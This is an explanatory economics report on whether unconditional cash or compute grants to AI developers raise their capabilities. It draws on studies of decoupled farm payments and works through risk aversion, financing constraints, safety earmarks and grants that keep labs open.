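# How unconditional funding and compute grants to AI developers affect capabilities

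## What an unconditional grant is, and why it might change nothing

An unconditional grant to an AI developer is money or computing power whose amount does not depend on what the developer produces, buys or achieves. A donation or a block of free time on a public supercomputer can take this form. Most other support grows with the recipient's activity. For example, a tax credit rises with research spending, and payments under a purchase contract rise with sales. Some funders hope to speed up AI, and others hope to help a developer without speeding it up. Both need to know whether unconditional grants lead to more capable systems, and whether they do so more or less than support that rewards output.

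No known study measures the causal effect of an unconditional grant on an AI developer, but economists have debated for decades how such grants affect farmers. They start from a short algebraic model in which, under certain assumptions, the grant changes nothing.

### The forms of support

*Capability* means what an AI system can do, such as write working software or prove a theorem. *Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run their systems. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on the pace of AI development, uses the term to cover both the specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. Compute is expensive. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

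*Production-linked support* is support that grows with the recipient's output or inputs. The table compares the usual forms, each with an invented example.

| Form | Example in AI | What makes the payment grow |
|---|---|---|
| Cash gift | A foundation sends a lab $50 million and attaches no terms | Nothing |
| Free compute allocation | A public computing centre gives a start-up one million chip-hours | Nothing |
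| Compute discount | A cloud company takes 20 percent off every hour a lab rents | Hours rented |
| Tax credit | A government refunds a tenth of a lab's research spending | Research spending |
| Purchase contract | A ministry agrees to pay a set price for each query a model answers | Queries answered |
| Milestone payment | A funder pays $10 million once a model passes an agreed test | Passing the test |
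| Prize | A sponsor rewards the first team to solve a set of open problems | Winning |

Real programmes are harder to classify. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) mentions the European Union's AI Factories, which give developers access to supercomputers, and a 2024 Japanese programme that subsidised projects to expand computing resources. Access to a supercomputer is an unconditional grant if each developer gets a fixed number of hours, but not if heavy users get more the next year. A scheme called a discount can also in effect be an unconditional grant. If the discount covers only the first thousand hours, a lab that rents five thousand saves a fixed amount and still pays full price for its next hour.

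The question comes from farm policy. In 1996 the United States replaced subsidies that depended on current prices and plantings with fixed annual payments based on what each farm had grown in the early 1990s. Farmers could switch to most other crops, or leave the land idle, and keep the money. Burfisher and Hopkins, in *Decoupled Payments in a Changing Policy Setting*, put the total at $36 billion between 1996 and 2002. Economists call such payments *decoupled*. Governments had a reason to favor them because the World Trade Organization (WTO) limits farm subsidies but exempts a "green box" of those it presumes to distort trade little or not at all. In 2004 a WTO panel found that the American payments failed the green-box test because recipients could not grow fruit and vegetables, according to *Domestic Support*, a note from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

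*How coupled are decoupled farm payments?* (Bhaskar and Beghin, 2007) compares two competing definitions of "decoupled". The WTO defines the word by the design of the payment, while the OECD defines it by effect and calls a policy fully decoupled if it "does not influence production decisions". Burfisher and Hopkins prefer the design definition because the same payment can have different effects in different markets. "Unconditional" is also best used this way, to describe the terms of a grant without assuming anything about its effects.

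### The benchmark

Suppose a lab is deciding how many units of compute, x, to buy. Each unit costs w. With x units the lab can supply f(x) of some service, which it sells at a price p. A funder gives it a fixed sum G. Its profit is

p·f(x) − w·x + G

One more unit of compute costs w and brings in p·f′(x), where f′(x) is the extra output from that unit. Extra output shrinks as the lab grows, so the lab goes on buying until

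p·f′(x) = w

and there it stops. G does not appear in this condition. The lab buys the same amount of compute whether G is nothing or a billion dollars.

Suppose a lab that buys x units of compute earns 20√x million dollars, and each unit costs $1 million. The next unit then brings in about 10/√x million dollars, which falls to $1 million when x reaches 100. So the lab buys 100 units, earns $200 million, pays $100 million and keeps $100 million. With a $20 million cash grant, it keeps $120 million but still buys 100 units, because the 101st would still lose money. If the lab instead got a 20 percent discount on every unit, it would buy until 10/√x fell to 0.8, at about 156 units.

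The result holds even if a lab cannot scale its training runs gradually and must choose between a small cluster of chips and a huge one. G adds the same amount to the profit from either plan, so the better plan before the grant is still the better plan after it. The Agricultural Policy Analysis Center, an American research group, similarly says that a lump-sum payment to farmers "literally falls out" of the calculation, whether it is one dollar or a hundred thousand.

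Support tied to production does change the condition. A subsidy of s on each unit sold turns it into (p + s)·f′(x) = w, and the lab expands. A compute discount lowers w, which also leads the lab to expand, and the effect can reach customers. In the model in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), a compute subsidy lowers the costs of a company that provides a large AI model. When compute is already fairly cheap, the company responds by charging other firms less to adapt the model. A fixed grant would give it no reason to cut that price. Westcott and Young make the same distinction between farm programmes in *Farm Program Effects on Agricultural Production*, where they say that fixed transfers have no direct effect on what farmers produce because they don't change the net return per unit.

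### What the benchmark takes for granted

The algebra is sound enough, but its assumptions may not hold. Conklin and Burfisher (2004) made this point about farms in *Analysis of Decoupled Subsidies*, writing that the result "rests on strong assumptions", such as complete markets and perfect information, which real markets are unlikely to meet. For AI developers, the first assumption to question is that the lab maximises profit. A non-profit lab that spends every dollar it can raise on research will spend the grant on research as well.

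Even if the lab does want profit, the derivation also assumes that its owners are risk-neutral, meaning that they care about average profit and not about how widely it might swing. Owners who dislike risk may dislike it less once they are richer, and may then approve a gamble they would have refused before. But the assumption may matter less than it seems. Chambers and Voica (2017), in *"Decoupled" Farm Program Payments are Really Decoupled*, show that lump-sum payments don't change production even under uncertainty, provided that farmers can also invest and find work off the farm. A farmer who is more willing to take risks after becoming richer can take them in the stock market instead of on the farm.

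The most disputed assumption is free access to finance. A lab that can borrow or sell shares to pay for every project worth more than it costs will have bought its 100 units before the grant arrives. Burfisher and Hopkins reason this way about farms. A lump sum doesn't change the rate of return on or off the farm, so it should not alter investment on the farm where capital markets work well. The agricultural economist Ray (2000) thought this unrealistic. In his view, payments join the money a farmer uses to run the farm, so "production is never decoupled from payments". He is surely right about a farmer who has too little money for the season's planting and can't borrow the rest. But if a bank would have lent the difference anyway, the farmer just borrows less.

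AI developers differ widely in how much a grant would change what they can afford. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which examines the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, counts $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) ranks the company's cash reserves at the end of June third among companies other than banks. A $50 million gift probably would not enable a project that such a company could not otherwise afford, but it might for a university group or a young start-up.

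The benchmark also requires that a lab's actions today have no effect on its future support. The American farm payments stopped meeting this condition within six years. Westcott and Young report that the 2002 farm act let farmers recalculate their "fixed" entitlement from what they had planted between 1998 and 2001, which rewarded those who had kept planting the subsidised crops. A lab that expects the next compute allocation to favour heavy users has the same reason to use its current allocation heavily.

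The final assumption is that the lab would stay in business with or without the grant. If it would otherwise close, the grant can determine whether it produces anything at all. Owners who would receive the money even after closing have no added reason to stay open, but they do have one if only an operating lab can collect. The 1996 farm payments had a mild condition of this kind, since the land had to stay in agricultural use even if nobody planted it. Free compute nearly always has a stronger one, because a closed lab cannot use it.

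### Free compute as saved cash

In the benchmark, a grant of compute has the same effect as a grant of cash, though compute may seem more likely to expand a lab's activity because labs use it directly to build capability. If a lab wants 100 units of compute and receives 20 for free, it buys 80 and keeps the money it would have spent on the other 20. It still ends up with 100 units because the grant lowers its total bill but not the price of the next unit, which determines how much it buys.

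The equivalence can fail when the gift is larger than what the lab wanted. If the same lab receives 150 units that it cannot resell, it will use all of them, since the last ones are still worth about 0.8 each to it and cost it nothing. If it can resell spare units at the full price of 1, it goes back to using 100 and sells 50. If the resale price is 0.9, it uses about 123. So a compute gift changes how much compute the lab uses only if the gift exceeds the lab's own demand and the lab cannot resell the surplus at full price.

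A real lab might not be able to cut its purchases by 20. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the company's contracts, and several of the largest leave little room for cuts. Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion up to July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion up to April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Other deals are more flexible. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus on a May 2026 agreement under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month and either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic also buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its supply, typically at a higher cost per unit. It would drop those expensive units first if somebody gave it free chips, so the benchmark can hold even for a lab with rigid contracts, as long as some of its purchases remain flexible.

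A shortage of chips is the more serious problem for the benchmark. Anthropic states in its filing that "customer demand exceeds available compute" and has done so consistently. Suppose a lab wants 100 units of compute and can find only 70 at any price it would accept. A grant of 20 units then raises its total to 90, because the lab has no purchases it wants to cut. A cash grant would only add to money that the lab already cannot spend as it would like. But if the lab can always get short-term compute by paying more, the shortage is only a high price and the benchmark still holds. Anthropic's account is consistent with either case.

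### Money earmarked for safety

Some funders reserve their gifts for safety research, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute and plans to put 5 of them into safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes this share for a lab under no regulation. If a donor gives 3 units for safety work only, the lab can use those 3 and add 2 of its own, so the total is still 5. The donor can truthfully report that all the donated compute went to safety, even though safety research has not grown. A gift of 12 units would force the lab to put more into safety than it planned, but safety compute would rise by only 7 units because the lab would withdraw the 5 it had meant to spend.

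This can happen without bad faith. In a passage that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" which it directs among research, customers and internal use. Its cash is also hard to trace. When Anthropic (2026) announced $65 billion of new investment in May, it expected the money to advance safety research, expand compute and scale its products.

A donor could require the lab to keep up its own safety spending, but would need to know what the lab would have spent without the grant. A public promise helps a little, because the donor could at least measure spending against it. In 2023, for example, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent systems. As Gan points out, the line between safety research and capability research is blurred, and legitimate safety work can advance capability. Matching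 each additional dollar the lab spends on safety is more likely to increase that spending than a fixed earmark, because it changes the return on the next dollar. Subsidies raise safety investment in the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), at public expense.

### Compute, capability and the industry

People who argue about grants often have different outcomes in mind: the recipient's compute, the recipient's capability, or the capability of the whole industry. A grant can change any of these without changing the others in proportion.

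If a gift does add 20 units of compute to a lab's 100, how much faster the lab's capability grows depends on where the units go and how research responds to compute. In Gan's model, half of a lab's compute goes to capability research, and the pace of progress rises with the square root of that research compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same calibration, so four times the research compute only doubles the pace. The 20 units would then speed up progress by about 18 percent if all of them go to research, by a little under 10 percent if the lab divides them as it divides the rest, and not at all if they all serve customers. These percentages are not forecasts, because the square root is an assumption made to keep the model tractable. Cash can also raise capability without any extra compute if the lab spends it on better researchers or better data.

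The effect on the industry depends on where the chips came from and who receives them. If the funder paid for new chips that no one would otherwise have built, the world has 20 more units. If the chips came from a fixed stock, another user goes without, perhaps a rival lab or a weather service. A small lab that doubles its compute and reproduces methods the leaders already have may greatly improve its own systems without advancing the best systems in the world. If the same lab discovers a new method and publishes it, its competitors may gain more than it does because they have more chips to run it on.

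## Theory: how a grant changes willingness to take risk

The benchmark lab ignored its grant because its owners cared only about average profit. If they also dislike losing money, a fixed sum can change what they are willing to try, even though it changes no prices. Economists developed this argument for farmers, who plant without knowing the weather or the price at harvest. A lab that pays for a large training run, the long computation that produces a new model, similarly learns what the model can do only after spending most of the money.

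### Risk aversion and wealth

A *risk-averse* person prefers a certain sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. Offered either $50 million or a coin toss that pays $100 million or nothing, she takes the $50 million, and she might settle for $40 million to avoid the toss. The richer she is, the less she would usually give up to avoid the same gamble, a pattern economists call *decreasing absolute risk aversion*. Makki, Somwaru and Vandeveer, in *Decoupled Payments and Farmers’ Production Decisions Under Risk*, give the example of a gamble that might lose $100, which would bother someone with $2,000 more than someone with $1 million.

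Absolute risk aversion is defined using a utility function U(W), the value a person places on having wealth W. It equals −U″(W)/U′(W), which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as the person gets richer. If U is the logarithm of W, the measure equals 1/W, so an owner whose wealth doubles becomes half as averse to a gamble of a given size.

The evidence that risk aversion falls with wealth is better for farmers as a group than for individual farmers. Makki and colleagues list several studies in which American crop farmers became less risk-averse as they got richer. But in interviews with 45 Minnesota pig farmers, only a third clearly fitted this pattern, and 18 percent became more risk-averse with wealth. Founders of AI companies may also differ from farmers, since people who greatly dislike risk seldom start companies.

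### Wealth, insurance and coupling effects

*The Production Effects of Agricultural Income Support Policies under Uncertainty* (Hennessy, 1998) divides the effect of a support programme on production into three parts. The *coupling effect*, which is the one in the benchmark, occurs when a programme changes what the recipient earns from one more unit. The *wealth effect* occurs when a programme makes the recipient richer and therefore less averse to risk. The *insurance effect* occurs when a programme pays more in bad times than in good ones, which makes the recipient's income vary less.

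Suppose demand for AI next year is equally likely to be strong or weak, and a lab will make $60 million if it is strong and lose $40 million if it is weak. A funder could give the lab $10 million either way, or $20 million only if demand is weak. Each plan costs the funder $10 million on average. With the fixed grant, the lab makes $70 million or loses $30 million, so the gap between the two outcomes is still $100 million. With the conditional grant, it makes $60 million or loses $20 million, so the gap narrows to $80 million. Both plans have a wealth effect, but only the conditional grant has an insurance effect. Neither has a coupling effect, because neither depends on how much the lab itself sells.

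An unconditional grant can therefore act only through the wealth effect. Bhaskar and Beghin report that Hennessy drew the same lesson for farm policy and advised that if governments want to avoid insurance effects, their payments should not vary with the source of the uncertainty.

The wealth effect also seems to be the weaker of the two risk effects. Hennessy simulated a corn farmer under a programme that paid the difference when the market price fell below a target. More support raised the farmer's use of nitrogen fertiliser by up to 15 percent and output by at most 2.75 percent. Anton and Le Mouël (2002), in *Risk effects of crop support measures*, calculate from his results that insurance accounted for about two-thirds of the effect and the change in price for about a fifth. That leaves roughly a seventh for wealth. In their own model of similar American payments, the wealth effect is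 about 1 percent of the total.

A payment whose written terms are fixed can still act as insurance if the payer tends to add to it in bad years. In the late 1990s the American government supplemented its fixed farm payments with extra money in years of low revenue. When Anton and Le Mouël modelled the fixed payments and the supplements together, insurance produced 83 percent of the effect on output. Mexico's comparable payments had no such supplement, and their insurance effect was negligible. A foundation that gives a lab a fixed sum, but tends to send more whenever investors lose interest in AI, also provides insurance.

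### How large the wealth effect is

To quantify the wealth effect, economists often assume *constant relative risk aversion*, which means that a person minds losing a tenth of her wealth equally whether she is rich or poor. *The decoupling of farm programs* (Féménia, Gohin and Carpentier, 2008) uses a standard approximation for such a person, in which risk lowers a plan's value to her by about γV/(2W), where V is the variance of profit, W is her wealth and γ measures her risk aversion.

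Suppose she puts an amount a into risky research. Each dollar earns μ on average, and the return has variance σ². Her total profit then averages μa and has variance σ²a², so the research is worth

μa − γσ²a²/(2W)

to her. One more dollar of research adds μ and costs her γσ²a/W in added risk. She stops where the two are equal:

a = μW/(γσ²)

The amount she puts at risk is proportional to her wealth. If W is $100 million, μ is 0.10, σ² is 0.25 and γ is 2, she puts $20 million at risk. A grant of $5 million raises both her wealth and the amount at risk by 5 percent. The amount at risk rises to $21 million, so only a fifth of the grant goes into risky research. A more cautious owner with a γ of 4 would go from $10 million to $10.5 million, also a rise of 5 percent. The percentage rise doesn't depend on γ, which is convenient because estimates of γ vary widely, from 1.4 to 18.8 in the studies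 of farmers that Anton and Le Mouël collected.

The exact proportionality depends on the assumption, which Makki and colleagues reject for agriculture because large and small farms respond differently to risk. The grant would have no wealth effect if absolute risk aversion didn't fall with wealth, and a more than proportional effect if it fell faster than in the formula. But these doubts matter little when the grant is very small relative to the recipient's wealth.

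A $1 billion grant raises the wealth of a developer worth $1.4 trillion by about 0.07 percent. If the developer already had $10 billion in risky research, under the formula it would add about $7 million. At half that valuation, its wealth would still rise by only 0.14 percent. For a start-up worth $20 million, $10 million of free compute raises wealth by half, so if it had $4 million at risk before, it would now risk $6 million. This assumes that the compute is worth its full price to the start-up. If the start-up can't resell the compute and would have paid only $4 million for it, its wealth rises by 20 percent.

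*Calibrating the wealth effects of decoupled payments* (Just 2011) gives a reason to take only the second case seriously. Just asked how sharply a person's risk aversion would have to change with wealth for a given payment to change output by a given amount. He concluded that changing risk aversion should not measurably change output unless the gain is "a substantial portion of wealth". The fixed American farm payments were not that large. Makki and colleagues report that all government payments in 1999 averaged 3 percent of recipient households' wealth, and that decoupled payments were about a quarter of that, or 0.7 percent. The billion-dollar grant is about a tenth as large relative to wealth.

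A grant that people expect to recur is worth more than one year's payment. Féménia and colleagues point out that farm payments raise the price of land, which also makes farmers who own land richer. When they included this gain in a simulation of American corn policy, they found the usual method had missed two-thirds of the effect on production. A lab's shares could rise in the same way if investors expected a grant every year. But ten annual grants of $1 billion would add at most 0.7 percent to the value of the $1.4 trillion developer.

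### Whose wealth counts

The W in the formula is the wealth of whoever decides, which can be very different from the value of the company. Suppose a founder owns 30 percent of the $20 million start-up. Her stake is worth $6 million, and the $10 million grant adds $3 million to it. That makes her 50 percent richer if she owns nothing else, or 25 percent richer if she has another $6 million in savings. An investment fund with $2 billion that owns 20 percent of the same company gains $2 million, or 0.1 percent, so it has almost no reason to change its attitude to risk.

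So the effect should be strongest where founders are in charge and have most of their wealth in the company. These founders are also the least able to respond to greater wealth as Chambers and Voica describe, by taking more risk elsewhere and leaving production unchanged. A fund can easily rearrange its other investments, but a founder who can't sell her shares and works full-time at the lab has little room to do that or to find outside work.

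Lenders receive the same repayment whether a model is a modest success or a triumph, so they gain little from a gamble and may restrict one through the terms of a loan. A controlling foundation has no personal fortune to protect, but if nearly all its assets are shares in the lab, it may still behave like a founder with all her money in one company. It may also care more about its mission than its wealth, in which case the formula is of little use for predicting its behavior. A foundation that worries about unsafe AI could use the financial security of a large grant to delay a release.

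### Inputs that raise or lower risk

So far the owner has chosen only how much to put at risk, but she also chooses what to spend it on, and some spending makes results more predictable. In 1978 the economists Richard Just and Rulon Pope proposed writing a farm's output as f(x) + h(x)ε, where x is the amount of an input the farmer uses, f(x) is average output, h(x) is how strongly chance affects output, and ε is chance. An input is *risk-increasing* if using more of it makes output more variable and *risk-reducing* if using more of it makes output less variable.

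Serra, Zilberman and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of Decoupling on the Average and the Variability of Output*, used this idea to work out how a lump sum changes a farmer's purchases. Write v(x) for the variance of output and R for the farmer's absolute risk aversion. The benchmark condition p·f′(x) = w then becomes

p·f′(x) − ½·R·p²·v′(x) = w

The second term adjusts for risk. If the input increases risk, the term makes the farmer buy less of it than a risk-neutral farmer would. A lump sum lowers R, which brings the term closer to zero, so she buys more. If the input reduces risk, v′(x) is negative and the term makes her buy more than a risk-neutral farmer would. The lump sum weakens this effect too, so she buys less. In both cases her output becomes more variable, but average output rises only if the input increases risk. A fixed grant can therefore reduce average production when there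 is a single input.

If safety work is risk-reducing, a richer lab may do less of it, at least where its owners value it as protection against loss. But it isn't obvious that safety work is risk-reducing. Economists long thought pesticides reduced risk because they prevent crop losses, but Serra and colleagues explain that later work found they can increase it. This happens when pests thrive in good growing weather, because pesticides then add most to the harvest in years that were already good. In their sample of Kansas farms, pesticides increased risk on average.

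Testing a model before release could follow either pattern. Suppose a new model has an even chance of flopping, which leaves the lab with $20 million, or selling well, which leaves it with $100 million. Without testing, half of the models that sell well later cause an accident. Testing prevents all of these accidents. The table shows how testing changes the spread of results (standard deviation), ignoring the cost of the testing itself.

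| What an accident leaves the owners with | Spread without testing | Spread with testing |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $33 million | $40 million |
| A loss of $60 million | $57 million | $40 million |
| Nothing, because they can walk away from the debt | $38 million | $40 million |

In the first row, an accident spoils a success but is still better than a flop. Testing is risk-increasing because it pays off only when the lab is already doing fairly well, as pesticide does in a good year. In the second row, an accident is far worse than a flop, so testing is risk-reducing. The third row has the same accident, but the owners can lose only what they had in the company, so for them testing is again slightly risk-increasing.

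In all three cases, testing raises average profit so much that any owner would pay a reasonable price for it. Wealth affects only the decision to run the least profitable tests, where cost and benefit nearly balance. A grant would tend to reduce this testing only if owners personally bear the cost of a very bad accident. Even then, the change would be small for a rich developer, because the grant would hardly change its risk aversion.

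### Gambling near failure

Limited liability, the rule that owners can't lose more than they put into a company, can also produce the opposite of the wealth effect. Jensen and Meckling set out the basic argument in 1976. When a company owes a lot of money, its owners keep the gains from a successful gamble while its lenders bear much of the loss from a failed one. Owners of a company close to failure may therefore take bad gambles, and a grant that moves the company away from failure can make them more cautious.

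Suppose a lab has $60 million and must soon repay $80 million. If it keeps the money, the lenders take everything and the owners get nothing. It could instead spend the $60 million on a training run that has a one-in-four chance of bringing in $160 million and otherwise brings in nothing. The run is a bad investment, since it brings in only $40 million on average. But if it succeeds, the owners keep $80 million after repaying the debt. The run is therefore worth $20 million to them on average, so they go ahead even if they don't enjoy risk.

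With a $60 million cash grant, the lab has $120 million if it plays safe, so it can repay the lenders and keep $40 million. If it gambles its original $60 million, the owners end up with $140 million a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $35 million. Playing safe is now better for owners who care only about the average, and risk-averse owners would prefer it even more strongly.

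A grant that makes the lab solvent may not be enough to stop its owners from gambling. With $30 million the lab could repay its debt and keep $10 million, but the gamble would still be worth $27.5 million to the owners on average. In this example, the grant must exceed about $53 million before they choose the safe option.

Although cash can make a failing lab cautious, compute that it can't resell gives it another chance to gamble. If the lab receives the training run as free compute, it still has only $60 million in cash, which isn't enough to repay its debt. The owners will use the compute because their only hope of keeping anything is a successful run.

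Few of the largest developers look close to this position. Anthropic has ample cash, though its long-term compute contracts are much like debts. The argument better fits a small lab with large bills and little cash. It is weaker for a start-up that has raised all its money by selling shares, because such a company has no lenders to bear the loss. Founders may also refuse a desperate gamble because a spectacular failure would make it hard to raise money for their next company.

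### Harm to outsiders

Both predictions concern only the owners' gains and losses. An AI system can also harm people who have no contract with the lab, and owners have a financial reason to prevent that harm only if they expect to pay for it. Suppose the $20 million start-up has a one percent chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but a court could take at most the company's $20 million, so the expected cost to the owners is only $200,000. They would refuse a $1 million precaution even if it removed the danger entirely.

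A $10 million cash grant gives the owners more to lose and raises their expected cost to $300,000. This works against the wealth effect, but they would still refuse the precaution. Free compute might not raise the cost, since a court can't seize chip-hours that the lab has already used. Fear of losing ground to a rival could make the owners even less careful. A funder who wants the precaution would do better to pay for it directly and check that the lab carries it out, because a general grant leaves the owners with nearly the same reason to skip it.

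## Theory: developers short of cash, and the comparison with production-linked support

The benchmark lab also had reason to ignore its grant because it had already raised the money for every project worth more than it cost. Many companies can't do this because they face a *financing constraint*, a limit on outside money that stops a firm from funding projects it expects to be profitable. A grant lets a lab in this position start some of those projects.

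### Why outsiders ration money

A lab with a good project might not find a lender at any interest rate, for a reason the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss explained in 1981. Suppose two kinds of lab, equally common, each ask to borrow $10 million. A sound lab is sure to earn $12 million. A reckless lab has a 40 percent chance of earning $24 million and otherwise earns nothing, so its project loses money on average. The lender can't tell them apart. If it asks for $12 million back, both kinds borrow and it recovers only $8.4 million on average. If it asks for more, the sound labs drop out, and the reckless ones repay at most $9.6 million on average. Because no interest rate would recover the $10 million on average, even the sound lab can't get a loan.

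The sound lab can solve the problem with its own cash. If it puts up $6 million and borrows only $4 million, a repayment of about $5.7 million covers the lender's average losses across both kinds of lab. The sound lab keeps $6.3 million, slightly more than it put in.

Good labs can be short of money even when everybody knows they are good, because outsiders can't easily check how the founders behave once they have it. *Financial Intermediation, Loanable Funds, and the Real Sector* (Holmstrom and Tirole, 1997) models this problem. In the model, a project either succeeds or earns nothing, and the founders can secretly run it badly in return for a private benefit. In an AI lab, that benefit might be the pleasure of research that interests the founders but helps no customer.

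Suppose a training run costs $100 million and has an even chance of earning $240 million if the founders work diligently. If they follow their own interests, the chance falls to one in four, but they enjoy a benefit worth $35 million to them. If S is their share of the $240 million, diligence is worthwhile for them only if

0.5·S ≥ 0.25·S + 35

so S must be at least $140 million. That leaves $100 million for outsiders when the run succeeds, or $50 million on average. Outsiders will therefore put up no more than $50 million, although the run earns $120 million on average. Offering them a larger share would only make matters worse, because the founders would then neglect the run and its average earnings would fall to $60 million. Holmstrom and Tirole call the $50 million *pledgeable income*, the most that a firm can promise outsiders without ruining its own incentive to work. The founders have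 to find the other $50 million themselves.

An investor who watches the founders closely can loosen this limit. Suppose a venture fund spends $5 million on oversight, which cuts the benefit of neglecting the run from $35 million to $20 million. The founders now need only $80 million of the proceeds to stay diligent, and the fund needs $20 million to make its oversight worthwhile. Other outsiders can have the remaining $140 million, so they put up $70 million. The fund invests $5 million of its own, so the founders have to contribute only $25 million. A lab with $50 million can raise the rest without supervision, a lab with $30 million needs the fund, and a lab with $10 million can't raise enough even with the fund.

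Developers can also borrow more easily if they have collateral, meaning property that a lender can seize if the borrower doesn't repay. A lender can recover part of a loan spent on chips by reselling them, but it can't recover wages the lab has already paid for research, and a half-trained model may be worth little to anyone else.

### The financing multiplier

Now suppose that the lab can choose the size of its project, and that costs and earnings grow in proportion. The lab has A dollars of its own, and outsiders fund a share λ of its total investment I. Then

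I = A + λI

which gives

I = A/(1 − λ)

In the training-run example, λ is 0.5, so each dollar of the lab's own money supports $2 of investment, and so does a $1 grant. The venture fund's oversight raises λ to 0.75, so a $1 grant supports $4 of investment.

Holmstrom and Tirole knew of no systematic evidence on the size of this multiplier, but they mentioned reports from Scandinavia that a dollar of collateral brought in about $1.50 of loans at the height of the 1980s boom. If the collateral was cash that the firm also invested, the multiplier was 2.5.

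The multiplier works only while the lab has good projects that it can't fund. Suppose a lab wants to invest $100 million, has $40 million, and can get outsiders to fund half of any project, so it invests $80 million. A $10 million grant lets it invest the full $100 million. With a $30 million grant, it still invests $100 million and uses the other $20 million to replace outside money.

Easier finance therefore increases the effect of grants on investment at some labs and eliminates it at others. If outsiders would fund 90 percent of a project, each grant dollar would support $10 of investment at a lab that was short of money. But a lab that wanted to invest $100 million would be short only if it had less than $10 million of its own. With more than that, it could invest the full amount without a grant, so a grant would not increase its investment.

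The formula gives the multiplier for a single lab, so it also overstates how much investment rises when a government funds many labs at once. In Holmstrom and Tirole's model, firms with more cash seek more outside money, which pushes up the return investors demand. Each firm can then raise less per dollar of its own, though total investment still rises.

### Grants that keep a lab open

The benchmark also assumed that the lab would stay open with or without the grant. According to a case study from DCANZ (2024), a dairy industry association, some farm economists object that firms which can't cover their fixed costs will leave the industry, and that a lump sum can keep them in it. Fixed costs are those a firm must pay to operate at any scale, such as rent and core staff.

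Chau and de Gorter (2001) modeled this objection in *Disentangling the Consequences of Direct Payment Schemes in Agriculture*. As in the benchmark, a lump sum doesn't change how much an open farm produces. But if only open farms can collect it, a farm can stay in business with one more dollar of fixed costs for each extra dollar it receives.

In the benchmark, the lab used 100 units of compute and earned $100 million before fixed costs. Suppose a funder offers either a $15 million grant to any lab that stays open or a compute discount of about 12 percent, which also costs the funder $15 million if the lab uses it. The table shows how many units the lab uses.

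| Fixed costs | No support | Grant | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 million | 100 | 100 | 128 |
| $110 million | 0 | 100 | 128 |
| $114 million | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| $120 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With fixed costs of $114 million, only the grant saves the lab. The discount costs the funder $15 million but raises the lab's profit by only $13.2 million, because it leads the lab to buy some compute that is worth less to it than the full price. Chau and de Gorter found the same weakness in price subsidies for farmers. They showed that a lump sum can raise an industry's output more than a price subsidy that costs the same per farm, if enough farms are on the verge of closing.

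The result changes if the comparison uses the total cost to the government. Each farm that a lump sum keeps in business also collects it, which raises total spending. Where consumers aren't already supporting farmers through higher domestic prices, the price subsidy always adds more output per dollar of total spending than a lump sum does.

Chau and de Gorter then simulated American wheat farming in 1998. Ending the fixed payments closed about 3 percent of farms and cut output by 3.4 percent, while ending the price subsidies cut output by 7.7 percent. The price subsidies had about twice the effect per dollar. The simulation probably overstates the effect of fixed payments because it treats all farms as equally large. If the farms closest to failure are small, as Chau and de Gorter acknowledge, saving them adds little output. Labs near failure may also be small, although a lab's output is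 harder to predict from its size than a farm's.

Some support has features of both unconditional and production-linked support. Suppose a ministry pays a lab a premium on each of the first million queries it answers and nothing extra after that. If the premium keeps the lab open, the lab will go past a million queries as long as each additional one brings in more than it costs. In *Cross-subsidization and Exit Deterrence due to Infra-Marginal Support*, de Gorter, Just and Kropp (2007) call this *cross-subsidy*, since profits on the supported units help to pay for the rest. They proved that a farm which stays open because of such support always expands until the market price just covers the cost of the next unit.

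De Gorter and colleagues estimated the effects of an American programme that topped up farmers' milk income when prices were low, on up to 2.4 million pounds of milk per farm each year. In the short run, the programme raised output 98 percent as much as a subsidy of equal cost on every pound of milk would have. In the long run, it raised output only 34 percent as much, but it increased the number of farms by 31 percent more than the full subsidy would have. Farmers had to produce milk to collect the money, and De Gorter and colleagues note that their argument doesn't strictly apply to payments that require no production. It therefore supports conclusions about free compute better than conclusions about cash that a lab could keep after closing.

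When a lab is short of cash, a grant can help keep it open even without requiring it to stay open. Suppose a lab expects to lose $10 million this year and earn $30 million next year, but will have to close if it can't borrow the $10 million. An unconditional grant of that amount would cover the loss, and the owners have good reason to spend it that way because they expect to earn more next year than they lose this year.

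Keeping a lab open doesn't necessarily increase the capability of the industry. Abler and Blandford (2004) point out in *A Review of Empirical Studies on the Production Impacts* that payments which keep farmers on their land reduce output if more efficient farmers would have taken it over, but increase output if the land would have gone out of farming. Similarly, if a struggling lab closes, a stronger competitor may hire its researchers and rent its chips, so saving the lab could slow the industry down. A rescue is more likely to help if the team has unusual knowledge that would be lost if its members scattered.

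### Spare cash and managers who want growth

Grants may also matter at labs that have plenty of money. A company with more cash than good projects could return the surplus to its owners, but its managers may prefer to spend it on growth, which gives them more power and often more pay. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) makes this argument about *free cash flow*, the cash left over after a company has funded every project worth its cost.

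In the benchmark lab, the effect could be very large. Suppose its owners are satisfied as long as they receive the usual $100 million, and its managers want the lab to be as large as the owners will allow. With a $20 million grant, the managers can expand to about 209 units, where the lab's profit before the grant, 20√x − x, falls to $80 million. The extra 109 units cost $109 million and bring in $89 million, and the grant covers the $20 million loss.

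A small grant can pay for this much growth because the first units beyond the most profitable size lose very little money. The managers would still expand to 173 units if the owners claimed half of the grant, but the lab would stay at 100 if the owners claimed all of it. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how closely the owners watch the managers, who must also be able to raise the rest of the $109 million.

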